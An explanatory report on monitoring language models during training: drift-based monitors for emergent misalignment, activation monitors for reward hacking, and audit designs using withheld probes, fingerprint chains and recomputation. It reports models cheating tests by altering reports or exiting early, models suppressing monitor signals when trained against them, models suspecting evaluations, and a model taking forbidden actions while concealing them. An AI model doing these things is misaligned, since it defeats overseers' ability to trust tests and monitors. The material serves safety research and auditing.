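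| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Drift along seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Drift along the main axis of the seven | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| A persona vector for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the change in the representations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Features from a small sparse autoencoder | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

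The monitor missed four dangerous checkpoints and raised five false alarms. The same method missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints when it used seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as formality and humour, and 43.9% when it used seven random directions. The monitor's advantage therefore comes at least partly from which directions it tracks.

A single axis accounted for 78.6% of the variation in drift between runs, with harmlessness and helpfulness falling as power-seeking rose. A chart of that axis alone would be easy to read but can mislead. Two Llama runs reached almost the same position on it, although one gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the other 29.2%, and they could be told apart only by using all seven numbers.

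The trait names shouldn't be taken too literally either. The directions overlap, and using only three of them (honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility) produced the same number of errors as using all seven. The traits that mattered most also differed from model to model. Movement along the "power-seeking" direction is a useful input to the alarm, but it isn't evidence that the model has begun to seek power.

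### How far to trust the error rates

The low error rates depend partly on the choice of a random forest. Nghiem and colleagues also tried gradient boosting, a related method, which missed 2.3% of dangerous checkpoints but flagged 11.6% of safe ones. A linear method missed 16.6% and flagged 21.1%. On the calibration data, the forest and gradient boosting were each slightly better on one of two criteria, so another team could reasonably have chosen gradient boosting and received nearly six times as many false alarms as with the forest.

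The monitor also needs calibration runs in which the model became misaligned, so a team has to misalign copies of its own model on purpose before it can rely on the monitor. When Nghiem and colleagues left bad medical advice out of the calibration data and tested on it, the monitor missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints in Llama and all of them in Qwen and Gemma. The remaining datasets had produced few or no dangerous checkpoints in these models. A random forest averages values it has seen, so it can't predict a rate of 20% if every rate in its calibration data was below 6%. In a related test with no harmful advice in the calibration data, adding runs on reckless sports stories reduced the share of missed checkpoints from 68.0% to 7.6%.

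The labels used for the test are uncertain. With 72 answers, a rate above 6% means at least five misaligned answers. A model whose true rate is 4% has a 16% chance of giving five or more, and a model whose true rate is 10% has a 14% chance of giving four or fewer. Some of the monitor's apparent errors near the threshold may therefore be errors in the behavioural test. The choice of grader seems to matter less. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from Google, graded the same answers from the last checkpoint of each of the 36 test runs and agreed with GPT-4o on which checkpoints were dangerous. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* objects that neither this monitor nor persona vectors have a null test, a check of what a method reports when nothing has changed.

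### Timing and cost

Trait-space monitoring gives little advance warning. In the 24 test runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps and the longest was 20. Llama's runs on risky financial advice had the most useful lead, averaging ten steps. All five false alarms occurred in runs that later crossed the threshold, so they were early rather than baseless. The 12 runs that stayed safe had no false alarms, but all 12 used the number sequences, which are a narrow sample of harmless training.

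The monitor saves developers from running most of the behavioural tests. Each behavioural test requires the model to write 72 answers of up to 600 tokens and the grader to make two judgements on each answer. The monitor only requires running 115 short prompts through the model. A developer can run it every ten steps and start the behavioural test only when the alarm goes off, which usually happens at about the checkpoint where the model would have failed the test.

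Calibration takes as much testing as it saves over the first dozen runs. For each model, Nghiem and colleagues measured behaviour at 156 calibration checkpoints using about 11,200 answers, enough to test all 13 checkpoints in 12 later runs directly. The calibration runs also have to be trained. A company that fine-tunes the same model every week for different customers would soon save more work than calibration required, but a team planning five runs would do better to test every checkpoint.

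### When the monitor stops working

| Test | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| System prompts reworded by another model | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| Sports stories, reckless and careful | 6.2% | 0.9% |
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 21.7% | 0% |
| Phi-4 14B, calibrated on the smaller models | 0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen 14B, calibrated on the smaller models | 100% | 0% |
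| Qwen 14B, calibrated on its own runs | 16.4% | 0% |
| Model already misaligned at the start | 100% | 0% |

Harmless fine-tuning also moves the representations. Nghiem and colleagues trained each model on 1,000 reckless sports stories and, separately, on 1,000 careful stories written for the same prompts. The careful stories caused 72% as much drift as the reckless ones in Llama and 65% as much in Qwen. The final rate of misaligned answers was at most 0.5% after the careful stories and between 7.4% and 26.4% after the reckless ones. The monitor could usually distinguish the two because the mixture of traits differed, but it missed four of Qwen's eight dangerous checkpoints.

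Longer runs make the problem worse. Over 626 steps of ordinary instruction data, the models stayed aligned, but an alarm based only on the main axis flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues solved this with a monitor that accounts for the number of steps and is calibrated partly on a long harmless run. It flagged at most 2.8% of safe checkpoints in any model and missed no dangerous ones. A linear version with all seven directions, which had been the best monitor for short runs, flagged 95% of Llama's safe checkpoints in the longer runs. A model can thus drift a lot internally while its answers change little. *Objective Matters* (2026), which measured unpleasant personality traits in models' answers, found that harmless fine-tuning caused only modest shifts, and almost none when the training included a penalty for departing from the original model.

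Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, raises the share of checkpoints missed by the two better methods to 21.5–21.7%. The monitor still ranks checkpoints well, with an AUROC (the chance that a dangerous checkpoint scores higher than a safe one) of about 0.93. But drift levels off within ten steps, compared with about 60 under LoRA, and the predicted rates are too low. Lowering the alarm threshold from 6% to 3.5% reduced the misses to 8.9%, but Nghiem and colleagues needed the true rates to find that threshold.

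Monitors transfer unpredictably to larger models. One calibrated on the four smaller models caught every dangerous checkpoint in Phi-4 but none in Qwen 14B, even though one of the four was a smaller Qwen. The monitor's output doesn't reveal this failure, because a healthy run would also produce no alarms. Before relying on a transferred monitor, a developer should fine-tune the new model on data known to cause misalignment and check that the monitor raises an alarm.

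The hardest case is a model that is misaligned from the start. Drift measures change since the beginning of the run, so it can stay near zero while the model gives harmful answers throughout. Recalibration helped only partly. At a threshold of 22%, the recalibrated monitor missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of safe ones, and lower thresholds flagged many more. The obvious precaution is to test the model's behaviour before training begins. Nghiem and colleagues leave open whether the method works for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives rewards, or for a model with a deliberately hidden fault.

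### A monitor prepared before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a monitor for models fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking. They trained one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on reward hacks, then trained classifiers to tell the two versions' activations apart. The classifiers' scores generally rose with the share of hacks in the training data when tested on new versions trained with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward hacks. The signal appeared early in Llama's reasoning and late in Qwen's, so a monitor that checked only the first part of each answer could work for Llama and fail for Qwen. However, the classifiers learned to tell versions of a model apart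 rather than to detect whether a particular answer cheated.

That method also requires a model that already hacks. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, prepared a monitor without such a model. They used GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on programming problems with automatic tests that it could trick in three ways. It could return an object that counts as equal to anything, end the test program before it checked the answer, or alter the test report. The model's instructions described all three tricks and forbade them. The original model cheated in five of 1,995 answers. After 360 steps of reinforcement learning, it cheated in 970 answers to the same problems.

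To build the monitor, Ustaomeroglu and Qu had a different language model write about 1,000 examples of reasoning followed by an answer. Roughly half used a trick, a quarter considered one but rejected it, and a quarter solved the problem without mentioning tricks. They then recorded the original model's hidden representations as it read these texts, so it did not have to cheat.

They then applied Representational Effective Theory (RET), a method they had developed earlier. An encoder reads the representations of all the tokens so far and compresses them into a macrostate zₜ of 128 numbers. A second network, T, predicts the next macrostate from the current one. Training minimises

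average of |T(zₜ) − zₜ₊₁| + 0.1 × labelling error.

The first part favours macrostates that capture where the reasoning is heading. The second part trains the first of the 128 numbers to indicate whether the current token belongs to a passage that adopts or carries out a trick, and the program converts that number into a score between 0 and 1.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze the monitor and applied it to 553 answers from the updated model. The AUROC for single tokens was 0.995, so a token from a cheating passage almost always scored higher than an ordinary one. They flagged an answer if at least 20 of its tokens scored above 0.7. This rule flagged all 278 answers that cheated and 14 of the 275 that did not. Ten of those 14 contained reasoning about tricks. In one, the model decided to cheat but stopped before writing any code.

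The token-level figure leaves out the hardest passages, because tokens in which the model only considered a trick counted as neither cheating nor ordinary. Several of the false alarms came from such passages. The test was also not fully blind. The researchers who designed the instructions for the synthetic examples had already read answers from the updated model and knew which tricks to expect, and they chose the 20-token rule after looking at such answers. A monitor built this way may miss a method of cheating that nobody thought to write examples of.

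RET was tested here on one model from before reinforcement learning and one from after it, with no checkpoints in between. The test shows that a monitor can remain accurate after the weights change, but it doesn't show when the monitor would first have raised an alarm. To track cheating during training, a developer could run the frozen monitor on a sample of answers from every checkpoint and plot the share it flags. That share would be more informative than any single alarm because early in training, when one answer in 400 involves cheating, false alarms at the measured rate would outnumber real ones by about 20 to one.

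The update may also have been an easy test for the monitor. Ustaomeroglu and Qu built other monitors from the updated model's answers or representations, and these also caught every cheating answer, with similar numbers of false alarms. Reinforcement learning had apparently changed how often the model cheated much more than how it represented cheating, but longer training could change both.

### Following a hack through an answer

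Ustaomeroglu and Qu also used RET to draw how cheating develops, with an encoder trained without labels. They sorted the macrostates into 64 clusters, merged these into 12 groups, and had another language model name the groups from samples of text. For each answer, a coloured strip shows which group every token belongs to. The strip follows changes over the course of one answer, rather than over training as in the frames described earlier.

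In one problem, the model had to write a whole number as a sum of six numbers containing only the digits 0, 4 and 7. The strip begins with mathematical reasoning and checking examples, then moves to reasoning about how the tests work, and ends with code for an object that counts as equal to anything. Across all 278 cheating answers, the macrostates on average moved closer to the clusters associated with cheating before the first token labelled as cheating. The model may already have been discussing tricks at that point, so this doesn't prove that the intention was visible in the macrostates before it appeared in the text.

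The groups associated with cheating contained 93.3% of the cheating tokens, but 28% of the labelled tokens in them were ordinary. One group mixed plans to cheat with legitimate worries about answer format. Training the encoder with labels for cheating and for the type of trick reduced the share of ordinary tokens to 12.9% and separated two of the tricks into their own groups. The version trained without labels is useful for exploring what a model does, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not test it as an alarm.

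A developer could compare such strips from successive checkpoints to see whether the model switches to reasoning about the tests earlier in its answer as training continues. This would show changes within an answer and changes over training in one live view, but the published strips all come from the same updated model.

### Training guided by the monitor

A monitor that detects cheating can also help prevent it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the reinforcement learning, starting again from the original model, and used the monitor's scores to change the rewards. Normally, passing the tests earned four points. In the guided runs, every token scoring above 0.5 lost four points, and an answer with at least 20 tokens above 0.7 earned nothing for passing. They trained for 720 steps, twice the original length, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

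Cheating stayed near zero in all three guided runs. On problems kept out of training, the guided models passed the tests honestly more often than the unguided models and the original model. Using a simple linear probe as the guide worked about as well, so the success doesn't depend on RET. A score based on the difference between two averages, which is how a trait direction is built, did not work. It also flagged ordinary text, rewards fell to zero, and the run stopped at step 90.

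Optimising a model against a monitor could make the monitor less informative, because the model may learn to lower the score without giving up the behaviour. This seems to depend on how the monitor is used in training. In other runs, Ustaomeroglu and Qu added the monitor's score directly to the loss, so that training adjusted the weights to reduce that score. With the main version of RET, cheating stayed low for about 300 steps but eventually returned in all three runs. They then passed the 553 earlier answers through the trained models. After 720 steps with the direct penalty, the monitors flagged none of the known cheating answers, even in runs where cheating had remained rare. After training with changed rewards, RET and the linear probe still flagged nearly all of them.

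The RET monitor stopped raising alarms because its scores no longer reached the old threshold. It still ranked cheating tokens above ordinary ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.992. A new threshold might restore the alarms, though nobody has tested this during training.

The low rates of cheating in the guided runs were measured with fixed rules that search the final code for the three known tricks, so they would miss other ways to cheat. In a separate experiment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu used the monitor to steer the updated model while it wrote. The known tricks disappeared, but one answer ignored its input and returned prepared results in the order of the tests. A team that trains with a monitor therefore needs another check that is not used in training, such as people reading a random sample of the answers that passed.

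## Using a live view in an audit

A developer debugging a run can redraw a confusing frame with other settings, or dismiss an alarm that looks false, without explaining the choice to anyone. An auditor has to show people who were not there, such as a regulator or the developer's board, what happened inside the network and how the developer responded. These people need evidence that the measurements came from the audited run, and that nobody chose the measurements or the rules for judging them after seeing the results.

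A live view can show what the developer knew and decided on day 6, provided it leaves a record that nobody can edit without detection. Checkpoint replay can supply most of the measurements later, but not this information.

### What to agree before training

Suppose that the 20-day run from the earlier budget, at $2,000 an hour, trains a language model with 70 billion weights. The job saves a checkpoint every 2.4 hours, or 200 in all, and the live view produces one record of measurements for each. Before the first training step, the developer and the auditor would put the following in writing:

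| What they agree | Example |
|---|---|
| Open probe set | 200 prompts that both sides have |
| Withheld probe set | 200 prompts that only the auditor has |
| Layers and positions | The residual stream at four depths, last token of each prompt |
| Schedule | One record every 2.4 hours |
| Measures | Effective rank and drift along three trait directions, with the exact code |
| Thresholds | The largest deviations in earlier healthy runs |
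| Response to one crossing | A behavioural evaluation within 12 hours |
| Response to two successive crossings | The run pauses until a named person decides |

The exact code matters because the same data can support different conclusions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main analysis by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, found that the scores of Anthropic's Claude models on a capability index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other ways of analysing the scores gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times. A developer who can choose the formula after the run can pick one whose result stays below the threshold.

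The withheld prompts guard against a different problem. *nostalgebraist's shortform*, by a pseudonymous blogger, criticises how Anthropic tested its Claude 4 models. Anthropic ran the same evaluations on many snapshots during training and used the results to guide it. If a developer continues until most of the tests pass, the released model will pass them by construction, even if it is misaligned in ways the tests were meant to detect. Anthropic did not state such a stopping rule; nostalgebraist inferred it. But the argument also applies to a probe set. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's models, trained directly against a monitor, stopped triggering it even on answers known to be cheating.

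The auditor writes 400 prompts, shuffles them, gives the developer half as the open set and withholds the rest. Suppose that at the last checkpoint 2% of the open prompts and 12% of the withheld ones fall on the unsafe side of a limit. With 200 prompts in each set, this gap is about four times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The developer has probably fitted the training to the open prompts, deliberately or not.

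Someone still has to pass the withheld prompts through the model without showing them to the developer. The auditor can do this during the run on a machine that the developer hosts but can't log into. A simpler option is to wait until training ends, then reveal the prompts and apply them to the saved checkpoints, but the results come too late to stop the run. Either way, once the developer has seen the prompts, the auditor needs new ones for the next run.

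### Fingerprints of checkpoints and measurements

A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 32-byte number that serves as its fingerprint. Changing a single weight gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. For each checkpoint t, the program computes the fingerprint Cₜ of the weights and the fingerprint Mₜ of the measurements, and combines them with the previous result:

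Hₜ = hash(Hₜ₋₁, Cₜ, Mₜ).

The developer sends each Hₜ to the auditor straight away. If someone later edits record 50, no value from H₅₀ onwards will match the auditor's copy. The auditor can also spot a missing record, because the schedule specifies when each one is due. All 200 values take up 6.4 kilobytes, and the auditor can learn nothing useful about the weights from them. Computing a fingerprint takes about as long as reading the checkpoint once.

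The auditor can also fingerprint the withheld prompts and send the developer the fingerprint before training, to prove later that it did not choose the prompts to produce a bad result. The fingerprinted file should include a long random number, or the developer could guess likely prompts and test each guess against the fingerprint.

Fingerprints show that nobody changed a record after sending it, but the record may already have been false when it was sent. The developer could have sent fingerprints of checkpoints from a different, better-behaved run. To rule this out, the auditor first checks that the final checkpoint matches the released model. If the developer trained the model further before release, the record has to cover that stage too.

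The auditor can then repeat parts of the training. For example, the auditor can start from checkpoint 120, train on the recorded data in the recorded order for 2.4 hours, and compare the result with checkpoint 121. Rounding differs between machines, so the auditor and the developer have to agree beforehand on how far the results may differ. Each repetition costs $4,800, so five cost $24,000, or 2.5% of the cost of the run. If the developer had faked 20 of the 200 intervals, five random repetitions would have only a 41% chance of finding at least one of them.

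*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to obtain evidence that depends less on the developer. It aims to let governments check that nobody is using large numbers of specialised chips for a training run that breaks agreed rules. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory, which an inspector could retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about the run to prove how it produced those weights, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

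Shavit designed the system to keep models, data and training settings confidential. It is only a proposal, and it depends on solving several technical problems. One is a new variant of proof of learning, which means showing that particular weights resulted from a stated training process. Shavit focuses on rules about training, but an auditor could also pass a probe set through such a snapshot and compare the result with the developer's record for the same step.

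### Recomputing a random sample

To test whether the measurements were right in the first place, the auditor loads some of the checkpoints, passes the probe set through them and recomputes the numbers. Checking all 200 is often unnecessary. Suppose that someone altered 5% of the records, or ten, and the auditor checks 30 at random. The first altered record escapes with a probability of 170/200, the second then escapes with a probability of 169/199, and so on. The chance of finding at least one is

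1 − (170/200) × (169/199) × … × (161/191) = 81%.

| Altered records | Chance of finding one in 30 checks | In 60 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 30% |
| 2 | 28% | 51% |
| 10 | 81% | 97% |
| 20 | 97% | Over 99% |

The auditor has to check 51 records at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten altered ones. Random checks work well against widespread falsification but poorly when someone changes only the one or two records that would have raised an alarm, which is more tempting. The auditor should therefore also recompute every record just below a threshold, the records around each alarm, and the last record before release.

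The auditor must choose the sample after receiving the fingerprints, and the developer must not be able to predict it. The comparison should use activations or summary measures rather than t-SNE or UMAP plots, which can arrange the same data differently each time. A mismatch doesn't prove fraud, because almost every record would differ from the recomputed values if the live view had recorded activations with dropout switched on.

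The auditor also can't use the checks to judge whether the developer chose a good monitor. A correct and complete record with no alarms is little evidence that a fault is absent if the monitor can't detect it, as with the trait monitor that failed on a larger Qwen model.

### Alarms, decisions and later questions

The record should include every alarm and what people did about it. An entry might state that drift along the harmlessness direction crossed its limit at checkpoint 84, that an evaluation two hours later found one misaligned answer in 72, and that a named researcher let the run continue and gave a reason. Adding the entry to the chain of fingerprints stops anyone from writing the reason after the outcome is known. The record must also cover the abandoned parts of the run. In *K2-Horizon*, training restarted more than 40 times from one checkpoint, and a history of only the successful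 attempt would make the run look uneventful.

Neither the training job nor any AI agent that helps to operate it should be able to edit this record. An October 2026 post listed in *Updates*, METR's list of its publications, argues that tools for observing AI systems should count as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. The list also describes two three-week tests of developers' systems for monitoring AI agents. One METR employee attacked Anthropic's system, and another attacked OpenAI's with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both tests found new vulnerabilities. An auditor could commission a similar attack on the live view before the run.

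Some questions arise only after release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, count working out what happened in an incident as part of oversight. If users discover in March that a model invents legal citations when pressed for time, investigators may want to know when the behaviour began. They can build a direction for it and track that direction through the saved checkpoints, even if nobody thought to measure the behaviour during training.

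To make this possible, the developer has to keep the checkpoints, training code, software versions, random seeds and order of the data. With these, hindsight logging can recover even measurements that require repeating part of the training. The 200 checkpoints take up 28 terabytes, or more if the developer also stores the optimiser's internal state, which is needed to resume training exactly.

### What developers disclose about internals during training

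Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, describe several checks on unfinished models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) was the first to include evaluations that used tools for interpreting a model's internal mechanisms.

Anthropic tested partly trained versions of Claude Opus 4.6 by their behaviour rather than their hidden representations, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. It took a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests of four versions, two of them only partly trained, and had another Claude model look for refusals and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Researchers reviewed the suspicious transcripts and found no explicit sandbagging. They also examined cases where scores had dropped a lot between earlier and later checkpoints.

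In 2026, Anthropic's checks on Claude Mythos Preview moved closer to a live view. The model's system card has a section titled "Large-scale monitoring of internal activations on reinforcement learning transcripts". According to *Section 4b*, part of an online summary of the card, an automated pipeline used sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress. It periodically sampled transcripts from post-training, the stage after pretraining, and flagged some for closer examination. *White-Box Interpretability*, another part of the summary, gives the cutoff as the 99th percentile of activation. Anthropic used the method again for Claude Opus 4.7.

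Flagging transcripts in which a "deception" feature is unusually active is useful for finding ones that people should read, but it would not be enough for an audit. The transcripts come from the model in training, so the inputs aren't fixed. If the program recalculates the 99th percentile for each sample, it also flags about 1% of transcripts every time, even if deception has become ten times as common. A fixed probe set and a cutoff from an early checkpoint would solve both problems. A harder problem, listed in *White-Box Interpretability*, is that a feature's effect can change during post-training. An auditor would have to test periodically whether the "deception" feature still has the same effect on the model's answers.

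OpenAI also monitors models during training, according to AIAIAI.FYI's news summary *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), which lists this alongside fixed tests, monitoring of internal use, and auditing agents that look for misbehaviour. Monitoring during training can rely entirely on what a model writes, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI watches hidden representations.

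### Models that suspect a test

Testing the model's behaviour at each checkpoint is simpler than examining its representations, but it works less well if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests new models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make misbehaviour detectable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

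Good results are harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested, even though suspicion doesn't prove that it changes its behaviour. A model can also suspect a test without writing it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts. *White-Box Interpretability* puts the figure at about 6.5% of turns in audit conversations, based on a tool that translates activations into words and may invent details. The figures use different units, so they needn't conflict. If each turn had an independent 6.5% chance, about 29% of five-turn conversations would contain at least one such turn.

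Representations can also provide evidence about misbehaviour itself. *Section 4a*, from the same online summary, reports that features for rule-breaking and concealment were active while Mythos Preview took forbidden actions, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of this. But a model may represent the probe prompts differently if they look like a safety exam. The auditor can include ordinary user requests in the probe set and measure test awareness as a separate trait. If awareness and harmlessness both rise at checkpoint 90, the model may have become better at recognising test prompts without becoming safer.

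### What outside evaluators have seen

No developer is known to give outsiders a live view of hidden representations, but some have given evaluators other kinds of access. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning, as described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

METR's later work at Anthropic went further in some ways. It ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny reports that METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR saw internal training metrics but neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Training metrics can include the loss and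 many other figures, but nothing METR has published shows that it followed activations during a run.

This access affected the findings. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up the company's research, though not yet by a factor of two. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

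Readers can't check most of this themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help rival companies move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

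An audit of hidden representations could reduce this problem by settling in advance what the auditor may always publish. The auditor could report how many records were checked and how many mismatches, alarms and overrides there were, even if the activations, the trait directions and the training schedule stayed secret. These figures would give competitors little help.

### Access, security, cost and authority

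Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding information about its safety work. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Anthropic instead gives METR staff access like that of employees and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and workspace. It also cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, who says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Recomputing measurements from a stored checkpoint is one such test, and an evaluator inside the company could do it without taking any material out of the company.

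Security is a strong reason to do the checks on the developer's machines, because every extra copy of the weights could be stolen. METR itself had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. If the auditor works on the developer's machines, only the fingerprints and the agreed results have to leave the building. The auditor then needs some assurance that those machines run the agreed code, and could get it, for example, by installing the code from a copy with a known fingerprint.

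The computing for these checks costs very little. A machine with eight H100s costs about $22 an hour at the October 2026 transaction price. If each record takes three minutes, checking 30 records takes 90 minutes and costs $33. Salaries cost far more, since METR's work at Anthropic took roughly 27 person-weeks. An audit of hidden representations also needs people for many of its tasks, such as writing withheld prompts and investigating mismatches. Small developers could share these costs by using the same auditor and code, though each would still need its own withheld prompts.

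Authority to pause a run is harder to arrange than access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted a weakness of companies' own reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed legislation based on five principles, including testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in AI companies. Embedded evaluators could see an alarm on the day it occurs, but what they could do about it would depend on the powers that the law or a contract gave them.

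The newsletter secureainow pointed out in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* that, in May 2026, no US federal framework required companies to submit to independent assessment of the risks from their internal use of AI. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have since pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Developers also set rules for themselves. According to *Section 4a*, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour period of alignment testing before Mythos Preview became available in the company's internal agentic tools. That rule delays a model's use and doesn't interrupt a training run, but a developer could write a similar one for alarms.

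The agreement should specify who decides after two successive crossings, who stands in on nights and weekends, and what happens if neither responds. In the example, the run then stays paused. If a developer refuses to let an outsider stop a run that costs far more than this one, the auditor can ask for a weaker right: to learn of every alarm within a day and to publish that the developer overrode one.
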